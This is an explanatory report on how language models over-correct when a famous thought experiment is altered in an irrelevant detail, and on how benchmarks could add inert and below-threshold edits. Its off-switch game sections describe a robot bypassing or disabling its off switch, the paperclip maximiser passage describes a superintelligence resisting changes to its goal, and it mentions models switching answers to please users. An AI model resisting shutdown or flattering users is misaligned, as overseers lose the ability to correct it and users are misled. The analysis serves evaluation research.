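# Over-correction: when language models treat any altered detail as reversing the conclusion of an alignment thought experiment

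## What does it mean to over-correct on an altered thought experiment?

A language model over-corrects when it is given a famous thought experiment with one detail changed and drops the well-known conclusion, even though the change has no bearing on it. This complicates a common test, in which researchers alter a premise and see whether the answer changes, to learn whether a model follows the argument or has only memorised its conclusion. Over-correction also changes the answer, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the model followed the argument.

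Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, gives a simple example. A person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both. Suppose a model recommends taking only the opaque box when given the puzzle in its usual wording. Someone then makes the opaque box red, which doesn't affect the problem, and asks again. The model has over-corrected if it now recommends both boxes because it assumes the red box means the puzzle has been altered and the usual answer must be a trap.

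That exchange is hypothetical. Evidence about what real models do comes mostly from riddles, engineering problems, clinical questions and moral dilemmas, and much less from thought experiments like this one.

### Terms

A *canonical case* is a well-known thought experiment in its usual wording, together with its standard conclusion in the literature. The *verdict* is the conclusion a case supports, such as "take one box". A *reversing edit* makes a different verdict correct. For example, if a coin toss decides what goes into the opaque box, there is no longer a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. An *inert edit*, such as the red paint, does not affect the verdict.

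A model makes a *recall error* when it gives the canonical verdict even though a reversing edit has made that verdict wrong. It *over-corrects* when it abandons the canonical verdict even though the edit leaves that verdict correct.

The recall error is the better documented of the two. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants, each designed to keep the shape of the reasoning but change the answer. The leading models were close to perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, where they often confidently reproduced the memorised solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a variant of the puzzle in which a breeding rabbit population follows the Fibonacci numbers. In the variant, the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population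 stays constant. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and answered with Fibonacci growth.

This report classifies errors by what happens to the verdict, whatever reasoning led to it, so a model that looks for a trick is not necessarily over-correcting. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) starts from the riddle of a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the paper's altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing left to explain. A model that still brings in the horse is looking for a trick that the edit removed, but its mistake is a recall error, because it has repeated the stock answer after the correct answer changed. It would be over-correcting if the edit only gave the cowboy a new hat, he still left on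 Friday, and the model concluded that the horse could no longer be the explanation.

### The three thought experiments

**Newcomb's problem.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the puzzle to the physicist William Newcomb and to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Evidential and causal decision theory give rival verdicts on it. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Because the predictor is reliable, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the agent should take one box. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. The prediction is already made and the choice cannot affect it, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The evidential verdict therefore depends on the predictor's reliability,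 while the causal verdict depends on the choice having no influence on the contents. An edit can reverse one verdict without changing the other. The coin toss, for example, removes the predictor's reliability, which reverses the evidential verdict but not the causal one.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot working for a human who may want to switch it off. The robot moves first and can act at once and bypass the switch, announce its plan and wait for the human's response, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether its plan will achieve that. The standard conclusion is that the robot should announce the plan and let the human switch it off. A rational human will stop the plan only if it is bad for her, so her decision gives the robot information it lacks. This conclusion depends on two premises: the robot is uncertain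 what the human wants, and the human is at least roughly rational. The paper also gives a counter-case, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

**The paperclip maximiser.** *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the premises in general form. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent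 agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The choice of paperclips is arbitrary, so replacing them with staples leaves the conclusion unchanged. Replacing the goal with friendliness to humans does change the outcome. By the reasoning of the 2003 paper, a superintelligence that starts out friendly would resist changes to that goal just as strongly, so people could rely on it to stay friendly.

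### Three ways of answering

A model given an altered version of one of these thought experiments can repeat the standard verdict regardless of the change, reverse the verdict whenever it detects a change, or work out whether the change affects a premise the verdict depends on. The table shows the results for Newcomb's problem when the question asks for the answer under evidential decision theory.

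| Way of answering | Usual wording | Reversing edit: a coin toss fills the opaque box | Inert edit: the opaque box is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the canonical verdict | One box: correct | One box: wrong (recall error) | One box: correct |
| Reverse on any change | One box: correct | Both boxes: correct | Both boxes: wrong (over-correction) |
| Work out whether the change matters | One box: correct | Both boxes: correct | One box: correct |

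Real answers are harder to sort than these rows suggest. In an informal experiment from early 2026, reported in the LessWrong post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, seven leading models all took one box in the ordinary problem. When asked whether their answer would change if the million became $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude said the logical structure was identical and the answer should stand, but admitted that one-boxing felt less compelling at the lower sum. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time and calculated that two boxes now had the higher expected value. Grok did the same calculation, got about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, and still chose one box.

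The follow-up question specified neither a decision theory nor the predictor's accuracy, so nobody can say whether DeepSeek and Kimi answered correctly or over-corrected, or whether Claude and Grok answered correctly or recited the standard answer. Under evidential decision theory with a 99% accurate predictor, the smaller prize reverses the conclusion, and DeepSeek is right. If the predictor is practically infallible, one-boxing is still correct under that theory, and Claude is right. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes before and after the change.

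### Behaviours that resemble over-correction

Models' answers vary with wording even when no fact has changed. Fascendini and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor formatting changes that preserved meaning shifted accuracy drastically. In the LessWrong experiment, ChatGPT's alternative responses to a single prompt differed on which of two puzzles it was more confident about. Over-correction is narrower, because it requires a changed fact in the case and moves the answer away from the canonical verdict. If a model changes its answer as often when someone rephrases the original as when someone repaints the box, it is unstable, and its changed answers on the red box are no evidence that it treats changes as tricks.

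A model can also change its answer to please the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) note in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that a more capable model can have worse judgement if its developer trained it more aggressively to please people. Sycophancy is a response to the user's opinion, so it can occur even when nobody has edited the thought experiment. The LessWrong post mentions that Claude sometimes changed its answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability and memory loss, after the user showed it a series of essays and walked it through the argument. Claude may have been persuaded or may have given in, but this was not over-correction, because the puzzle stayed the same. Sycophancy and over-correction can also occur together. Asking "Would your answer change if...?" hints that the answer should perhaps change, and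 a model that then switches could be responding more to the hint than to the edit.

A model may also have good reasons to reject a canonical verdict, as philosophers do. In a 2020 survey cited in the same LessWrong post, about 39% of professional philosophers took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the largest single group. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for that answer through a series of related problems, including one in which the prediction is the same for every participant, and asks at which step an opponent would begin to disagree. The verdict on the off-switch game can also be questioned. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human irrationality, and objects that the original paper's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. A model that doubts the verdict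 on those grounds has given a reason to question a specific premise, which it has not done if it doubts the verdict only because the switch is now green.

Restoring the original wording is a practical way to check for over-correction. Suppose a model takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes have been painted. If it goes back to taking one box when the prompt no longer mentions the paint, it was over-correcting, because someone who had really changed their mind about the problem would take both boxes whatever their colour.

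Test designers can avoid part of the difficulty by saying which theory an answer should follow. The question "What does evidential decision theory recommend?" has a right answer, so a model that changes its answer after an edit that doesn't affect what the theory recommends has made an error. DTBench, a decision-theory benchmark from the research group Redwood Research, separates questions with objectively correct answers from questions that probe a model's attitudes. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 of the first kind and 130 of the second, which include whether to take one box.

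### Why it matters for safety arguments

Arguments that a system is safe are conditional, much like thought experiments. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes safety assurance as the process by which designers convince themselves and other stakeholders that a system is acceptably safe, and explains that they normally argue this only for particular environmental conditions. Reviewers will therefore keep seeing familiar arguments with altered details, such as a new operator, a larger model, or a renamed component. Only some of these changes invalidate the argument.

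Researchers are already trying out language models as reviewers of this kind. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested several on assurance cases, the structured documents that set out such arguments for safety-critical systems. It concluded that the models can be effective assistants but cannot yet replace human reviewers, partly because they hallucinate and write comments too generic to use. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write that a core hope for managing AI risks is that AI systems will help people understand their situation and develop ways to reduce those risks. Much of that work depends on judging arguments that no experiment can settle.

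Over-correction can lead a reviewing model to dismiss a valid warning, even though it might look like caution. For example, the model might read about a staple maximiser, notice that staples are not paperclips, and conclude that the usual worry no longer applies, although the worry doesn't depend on which object is being made. Sometimes over-correction would only waste time, as when the model rejects a sound safety argument because a component has a new name.

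Models are closer to reliable judgement on some tasks than on others. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge about decision theory is hardly the obstacle. But the vast majority of those questions are original, so the score is little evidence of how a model handles a famous case it has seen many times. When rating arguments against a position, the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

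None of these figures isolates over-correction, but one failure that Cooper and colleagues described in the 2025 dataset paper looks related to it. The argument under review is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three expert raters scored the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better critique in the same dataset identifies a hidden "ought" in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 gave the objection 0.9 and described the supposed flaw as a fallacy, which is well known but which the first premise does not commit.

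## Why can a test made only of reversing edits not detect it?

A model that always over-corrects gives the right answer after every reversing edit. If a test contains only reversing edits, the model gets full marks, the same score as a model that followed the argument each time.

### How the mix of edits sets the score

In a test where each case has two possible verdicts, such as one box or two boxes, suppose a share q of the altered items are reversing edits and the rest are inert. A model that always reverses is right only on the reversing edits, so it scores q. A model that always recalls the canonical verdict is right only on the inert ones, so it scores 1 − q. When half the edits are reversing, both models score 50%, which is no better than chance. When all of them are, the model that always reverses scores 100% and the model that always recalls scores 0.

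Real models are rarely so consistent, and describing one takes two numbers. The hit rate, h, is the share of reversing edits after which the model changes its verdict. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of inert edits after which it does so. Its score on the altered items is then:

score = q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

When q = 1, the second half of the formula is zero whatever the value of f, so the score does not measure false alarms. Adding more items of the same kind would not change that.

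Adding a few items with inert edits helps little if the test reports only a total score. The table compares the two habits with a model that reasons about each edit. This model never reacts to an inert edit but misses one reversing edit in ten.

| Share of reversing edits | Always reverses | Always recalls | Reasons, but misses one reversing edit in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
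| 90% | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

When every edit reverses the conclusion, the model that reverses its answer by habit scores higher than the model that reasons. When 90% of the edits do, the two models score one point apart, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of a few hundred items.

Adding the original wording to the test does not solve the problem, because a model that reverses its answer whenever it spots a change still gets both the original and the reversing version right. A third version with an inert edit, one that should not change the answer, exposes this habit. With one version of each kind, a model that reverses on every edit scores two out of three, and so does a model that ignores edits. That can still pass for a fair result, so the joint score, the share of groups in which the model answers every version correctly, is more useful. Both models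 have a joint score of zero. A model that knows the original answer and reverses at random with probability p, whatever the edit, gets a whole group right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than one in four.

A test made only of reversing edits is worst at detecting over-correction when the puzzle has only two possible verdicts, as Newcomb's problem does. A model that suspects a trick can pass by switching to the other verdict, while in an open-ended puzzle it must still find the new answer. But many altered puzzles have a new answer that is obvious by design, and for those, "give the simple answer" works almost as well as "reverse the verdict".

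### What the well-known tests contain

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote only reversing edits for *PHANTOM RECALL*. One of them changes a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the classic version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so they never meet. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one wrote that it was reading the clockwise instruction as "randomly pick a direction". Painting the ants red would have been an inert edit, since the answer would still be 3/4, but the test includes no inert edits.

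The best of the eleven models, OpenAI's o3, solved 89 of the 149 variants, or 60%. GPT-4o solved 30%. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the study date from October 2024 to May 2025, so these figures are out of date. The paper also rewrites 43 of the open-ended variants as questions with a restricted set of answers. This changes the format of the question but not the facts of the puzzle, so it can't replace an inert edit.

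The gap in the design matters most for the paper's proposed remedy, a prompt with instructions not to use memorised solutions or assume "standard" interpretations. The prompt raised the five open models' scores on the 149 variants by 5 to 10 percentage points. The models may have read the puzzles more carefully, but simply becoming less inclined to give familiar answers would also have raised their scores on these items.

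Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with the smallest edits they could and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all become the same colour. The answer is no, but showing this takes a proof. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

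Every model did worse on the unpuzzles, the easy versions, than on the puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79% on the puzzles and 18% on the unpuzzles, while o3, which did best on the unpuzzles, scored 88% and 74%. These models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The study includes a control that suits its purpose. For 64 of the unpuzzles, it adds a version with the same logic in a new setting. In one, chameleons become football fans who change clubs. All the models did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles (GPT-4o, for example, rose from 33% to 52%), which is evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzles was causing errors. But the new versions keep the unpuzzle's answer, not the original's, and no longer look like a famous puzzle, so they cannot show whether a model abandons a familiar answer that is still correct. Unpuzzles are defined by their difficulty, so a few might share the original's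 answer, but the main results do not report those separately.

Malek and colleagues also read the models' working and found direct evidence that a correct verdict on a reversing edit can come from bad reasoning. OpenAI's o1 answered the chameleon unpuzzle correctly, but it did so by reusing the proof from the original, finding that the contradiction no longer arose, and concluding that the answer must be yes. It never showed how the chameleons could do it. GPT-4o solved only 19 of the 97 unpuzzles, and 13 of those 19 solutions contained erroneous or superfluous material from the original puzzle. These are not examples of over-correction, but a test that scores only the verdict would have credited them all as reasoning.

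PuzzleTrivial, the puzzle set in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, has 80 questions based on ten puzzles, including the one about infertile rabbits. By design, each altered puzzle has a different answer from the original. The main finding is that extended reasoning often lowered accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right 68% of the time without it and 37% with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 73% of the time without it and 53% with it, although Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same in both modes. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* attributes the drop to rigidity in the reasoning models, and the rabbit transcript supports that. But a model more inclined to assume that an altered puzzle must be trivial would also score higher on this test, and some items encourage that assumption by asking for the simplest valid solution.

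The same paper's mathematics set shows how a sensible quality check can remove the items that would expose over-correction. A language model proposed 450 altered versions of 90 competition problems. The researchers kept only the 34 that were mathematically valid, were solvable, and led to a different solution from the original. This check also removed any version that changed a detail but kept the original solution.

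The collection closest in subject to alignment thought experiments is *Misguided Attention*, by the GitHub user cpldcpu and contributors (2024). It includes a trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead, a Schrödinger's cat that is dead before it goes into the box, and a Monty Hall game with two cars and one donkey, where the player should keep the first door. As of January 2025, the notes beside the prompts mostly recorded failures, though cpldcpu said models had steadily improved, especially since o1.

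Nearly every prompt in the collection changes the answer, and none is labelled as a control. One seems to be an accidental control, which retells the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage with characters from the video game *Doom*. The hero can teleport with one companion at a time. If he leaves them alone together, the bunny will eat the monster, and the monster will eat the scientist. The monster takes the place of the goat, and the classic solution still works. A model that treated the teleporter as a trick and sent everyone across at once would be over-correcting, but one such item is too few to measure how often that happens.

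The most careful design comes from outside puzzles. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, built 67 "traps" from textbook problems in atmospheric science. Each trap changes one condition so that the usual method gives a wrong result, for instance by pushing an approximation outside the range where it holds. They computed this wrong result in advance. If a model's answers all came within 2% of it, they could attribute the failure to the usual method rather than to some other slip. They counted a failure only when the model had solved the original problem, which excludes models that never knew the physics.

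Across nine model configurations, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the weakest down to 3%. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the predicted wrong answer. The study also includes 2,180 reworded problems with unchanged answers, and no model's accuracy differed significantly between these and the originals. But rewording changes no facts, so these problems measure only the noise floor. They don't show what a model does when a fact changes and the textbook method is still correct. The traps don't show this either, because each was selected to make that method fail.

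### Adding edits that should change nothing

Researchers working on language and vision systems had worked out most of the remedy by 2020. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset creators make small edits to their test items that typically change the right answer. They then counted how often a model got every item in a related set right, which is the same measure as the joint score, with a different name.

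Contrast sets worked for ordinary datasets even though most of the edits changed the answer. A program that classifies film reviews usually can't tell which of two reviews is the original, so it can't follow the rule "reverse whenever something has changed". A language model can follow that rule on Newcomb's problem, because it was trained on many copies of the usual wording and can detect changes to it. A contrast set built from famous cases therefore needs some edits that leave the answer unchanged.

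*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that includes invariance tests and directional tests. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city in a customer's complaint, and requires the program's output to stay the same. A directional test makes a change with a known effect and requires the output to move the right way, or at least not the wrong way. For example, adding an insult to the complaint should not make a program rate it as more positive. An altered thought experiment needs an invariance test for the red box and a directional test for the coin toss.

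Work on image classifiers explains why neither kind of test can replace the other. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen and colleagues found two kinds of error in the same networks. A classifier is too sensitive if a change no person would notice alters its label, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the picture comes to show something else. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then found that defences against excessive sensitivity made classifiers worse at detecting changes that mattered.

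In these terms, a recall error is excessive invariance, and over-correction is excessive sensitivity to changes in a familiar case. In vision models, reducing excessive sensitivity caused excessive invariance. Training a language model to stop reciting famous answers could do the reverse and make it react to every change. The image results don't prove that this happens to language models, but they are a good reason to measure both errors after any attempt to reduce one.

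Haas and colleagues raised the same concern about tests of moral judgement in February 2026, when they published a plan in *Nature* for evaluating whether language models are morally competent. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for morally relevant reasons. What they call the *facsimile problem* makes it hard to infer competence from performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead emphasises that models may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

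The plan proposes, among other things, asking models questions they have not seen before. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors teaches. New questions help rule out memorised answers, but they are less useful for learning how a model treats a famous argument, because the case must then stay recognisable. A famous case can be altered and still be recognisable, but a model can respond to the change without reasoning, by reproducing the pattern "altered puzzle, so the usual answer is wrong".

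To address that pattern, Haas and colleagues propose giving each question a range of details that testers can swap, some morally relevant and others not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but planning a surprise party can excuse it. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday changes nothing. A model that condemns the lie on both days but accepts it for the party has responded to the detail that matters. That set of answers is much harder to produce with a single habit, such as reversing the verdict after every edit.

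A test made only of irrelevant changes would have the opposite blind spot. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model picks out the same moral features in a short story after morally irrelevant changes. It compares paired responses by a fixed rule, so it needs no second model as a judge. This finds unstable answers efficiently, but a model that listed the same features for every story would look perfectly stable. Here q = 0, and the model that always recalls scores 100%.

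### Is recall the bigger problem?

A test designer might reply that recall errors are far more common, so time spent on inert edits would be better spent on more reversing ones. Existing results seem to support this. *PHANTOM RECALL*, the unpuzzles and PuzzleTrivial all showed models reciting old solutions on a large scale, and these tests were designed to look for that error.

A test made only of reversing edits is sound for detecting when a model fails to respond to changes that matter. If the test has only two possible verdicts, over-correction cannot lower the score, so a low score means the model missed such changes. The 2025 results are therefore still evidence about the models of that year.

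These test results are weak evidence that recall is the more common error, because the tests had almost no items on which over-correction could appear.

Recall errors also become rarer as models improve. Ran and colleagues found that stronger models fell into fewer traps, and that extended reasoning reduced failures in every model they tried it on. The 3% failure rate at the top probably makes the strongest models look better than they are, because GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, had proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and every trap had to be solvable by a frontier model. The decline also appears on the 64 unpuzzles that have a football-style twin, where o3 scored 75%, compared with 73% on the original puzzles.

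The missing controls start to matter when a model scores high. If a model fails most reversing edits, there is little reason to suspect that it reverses its conclusion after every edit. Once it passes nearly all of them, it may have learned to check the premises, or it may have learned that a famous puzzle with a strange detail is a trap. Several of these collections are public, so later models may well have trained on them.

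An apparent improvement on altered items can come with a large loss that only a control on the original items reveals. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* reports that cutting short Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Without the second result, less reasoning would seem to stop the model from reciting old solutions. The loss on the originals was not over-correction, since those problems are hard and the model had less time to solve them.

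Adding one inert version of each of the 25 puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* would take modest effort, making the set of altered items about 17% larger. The results on the inert items would need to be reported separately, because a model that always reversed would score zero out of 25 on them but still 149 out of 174, or 86%, on the combined set. Twenty-five items are enough to catch a model that reverses by habit, but ruling out occasional over-correction would take more, since a model that made no mistakes on 25 could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 11%.

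## How can one tell which edits reverse a verdict and which leave it alone?

Whether an edit reverses a verdict depends on the argument behind the verdict, not on how noticeable the edit is. Painting a box in Newcomb's problem is easy to notice but doesn't affect the verdict. With a 99% accurate predictor, lowering the large prize from $1,100 to $1,001 reverses the evidential verdict, even though the change looks trivial. A test designer therefore has to find the premise that the verdict depends on and work out how far it can change before the verdict does.

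This work produces an *item family*, which consists of a base version of the case and edited versions that each differ from it in one respect. A full family contains a reversing edit, an inert edit and a *below-threshold edit*, which changes a quantity that matters, but by too little to alter the verdict. Below-threshold edits catch a model that has learned a rule only slightly better than "every change matters". For example, a model that ignores colours but reverses its verdict after any change in the numbers would pass on both the red box and the coin toss, but would fail when the predictor's accuracy drops from 99% to 90%, which doesn't change the correct verdict.

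### Newcomb's problem

The famous versions of Newcomb's problem leave out numbers that a base version needs. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, says only that the prediction will "almost certainly" be correct. A popular retelling, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, has a predictor that was right on all 100 observed occasions. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports David Wolpert and Gregory Benford's suggestion that the whole dispute arises because people fill in the missing details differently. Whether or not they are right, nobody can tell if changing a quantity reverses the verdict when the base version never fixed that quantity.

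Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, *a* the small prize and *b* the large one. Under evidential decision theory the two choices are worth:

one box = p × b

both boxes = a + (1 − p) × b

Taking one box is better when p × b is larger than a + (1 − p) × b, which simplifies to:

p > (a + b) / 2b

For prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, so the predictor only has to do slightly better than a coin toss. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) expresses the same threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one, and remarks that this is not a very high standard of reliability.

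The table applies the formula to several edits. Each row except the sixth makes a single change to the base version.

| Version | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Evidential verdict | Causal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 99% accuracy, $1,000 and $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box | Both |
| Accuracy falls to 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box | Both |
| Accuracy falls to 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both | Both |
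| Large prize falls to $1,100 | $1,089 | $1,011 | One box | Both |
| Large prize falls to $1,001 | $990.99 | $1,010.01 | Both | Both |
| Large prize falls to $1,001, perfect predictor | $1,001 | $1,000 | One box | Both |
| Predictor fills the box after watching the choice, with a 1% error rate | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box | One box |

The values come from evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory gives the same values in the last row, because there the choice affects what goes into the box.

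Whether an edit reverses the verdict can depend on other details of the problem. The LessWrong experiment used a $1,001 prize without stating the predictor's accuracy. That prize raises the accuracy threshold to about 0.9995, which a perfect predictor meets and a 99% accurate one does not. Multiplying both prizes by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, although it changes more of the text than lowering one prize does.

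Ribeiro and colleagues built the same contrast into CheckList's tests of a program that judges whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a person's name in both questions should not change the program's answer, but changing it in only one should make the questions different. A list of "harmless kinds of edit", such as names or currencies, therefore can't replace checking each edit against the argument.

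Even "99% accurate" can be ambiguous. Suppose 99 of every 100 players take one box, and the predictor predicts one box every time without looking at the player. It is right 99% of the time, but the million is always there, and anyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. Lewis's formula handles this by averaging the accuracy for people who take one box and the accuracy for people who take both. The average of 100% and 0% is 50%, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The base version should specify that the predictor is 99% accurate for each group.

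A good below-threshold edit also keeps some distance from the threshold. At 51% accuracy, taking one box still has the higher expected payout, $510,000 against $491,000. But Lewis notes that *r* may be somewhat larger if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If the player values the small prize at more than a fiftieth of the large one, the verdict flips at 51%. At 90%, the small prize would have to be worth more than four-fifths of the large one, which is hard to believe. The reversing edit to 50% avoids this problem because the chance of finding the million is then the same whichever choice the player makes, so taking both boxes is better for anyone who prefers more money to less.

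### Why the answer key has to name a theory

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in every row of the table except the last. Lewis defends that answer and would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was. If a model reasons this way and the answer key is based on evidential decision theory but isn't labeled that way, the model will seem to get the base version wrong and then to ignore the drop in the predictor's accuracy to 50%, even though it has applied one theory consistently to both versions.

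Naming the decision theory makes the test fairer and more informative, because the same edit can then reverse the verdict under one theory and leave it unchanged under another. Letting the predictor watch the choice reverses only the causal verdict, while cutting the predictor's accuracy to 50% reverses only the evidential one. A model that reverses its verdict whenever it notices a change will therefore get each edit wrong under one of the two theories, even though both edits alter something important.

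If a question asks only what the player "should" do, an edit can reverse the answer without reversing the verdict of either evidential or causal decision theory, because the player may be unsure which theory is right. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue that an altruistic person in this position should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. With a perfect predictor and the usual prizes, evidential decision theory puts one box ahead by $999,000, and causal decision theory puts both boxes ahead by $1,000. Someone who weights those differences by their confidence in each theory will take one box even if they are 99% sure of causal decision theory. If the prize in the opaque box is cut to $1,001, the evidential advantage shrinks to $1, and the same person will take both boxes even if they are 99% sure of evidential decision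 theory.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game can be checked the same way, but the calculation must also include the human's reliability. Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

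Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*. She allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring and acting have equal value when the error rate e is 0.4. An edit that sets the error rate to 10% is below this threshold. It makes deferring worth 5, so the robot should still defer. An error rate of 45% makes deferring worth 1.5, so the robot should act.

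Giving the good and bad outcomes the same size keeps the item simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If both outcomes are equally large, she is equally likely to misjudge either, so one error rate is enough to describe her.

An error rate that is tolerable in one version of the thought experiment can reverse the verdict in another. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice errs more than about 1.2% of the time, booking at once becomes the better choice. The 10% error rate that left the verdict unchanged in the previous example would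 therefore reverse it here.

One formula covers both cases. Let *G* be what the good outcomes contribute to the plan's expected value and *L* what the bad ones subtract. As long as the plan is worth trying at all, meaning that G is larger than L, the robot should defer when:

e < L / (G + L)

In the first example G is 6 and L is 4, which gives 0.4. In the hotel example G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, which gives roughly 0.012. The robot stands to gain little by asking Alice, because the booking is unlikely to be bad and little would be lost if it were, so even rare mistakes by Alice cancel the benefit. Neth points out that a similar case exists for any error rate above zero, if the robot is confident enough.

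#### Why certainty alone gives a tie

Making the robot certain of its plan's value does not reverse the verdict that it should defer to an infallible human, even though the standard argument relies on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, because the human will allow the plan. If it is certain that the plan is worth −10, switching itself off and deferring are both worth 0. In both cases deferring is still among the best options, though no longer the only one.

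This matches the theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. They also show that once the robot is certain, deferring remains optimal only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a model where the human sends a signal about her preferences. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, a robot that is certain will disable it.

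A designer who wants certainty to reverse the verdict should therefore include a small human error rate in the base version. The table shows the difference.

| Version | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 60% sure the plan is good, human never errs | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| Robot certain, human never errs | 10 | 10 | Tie |
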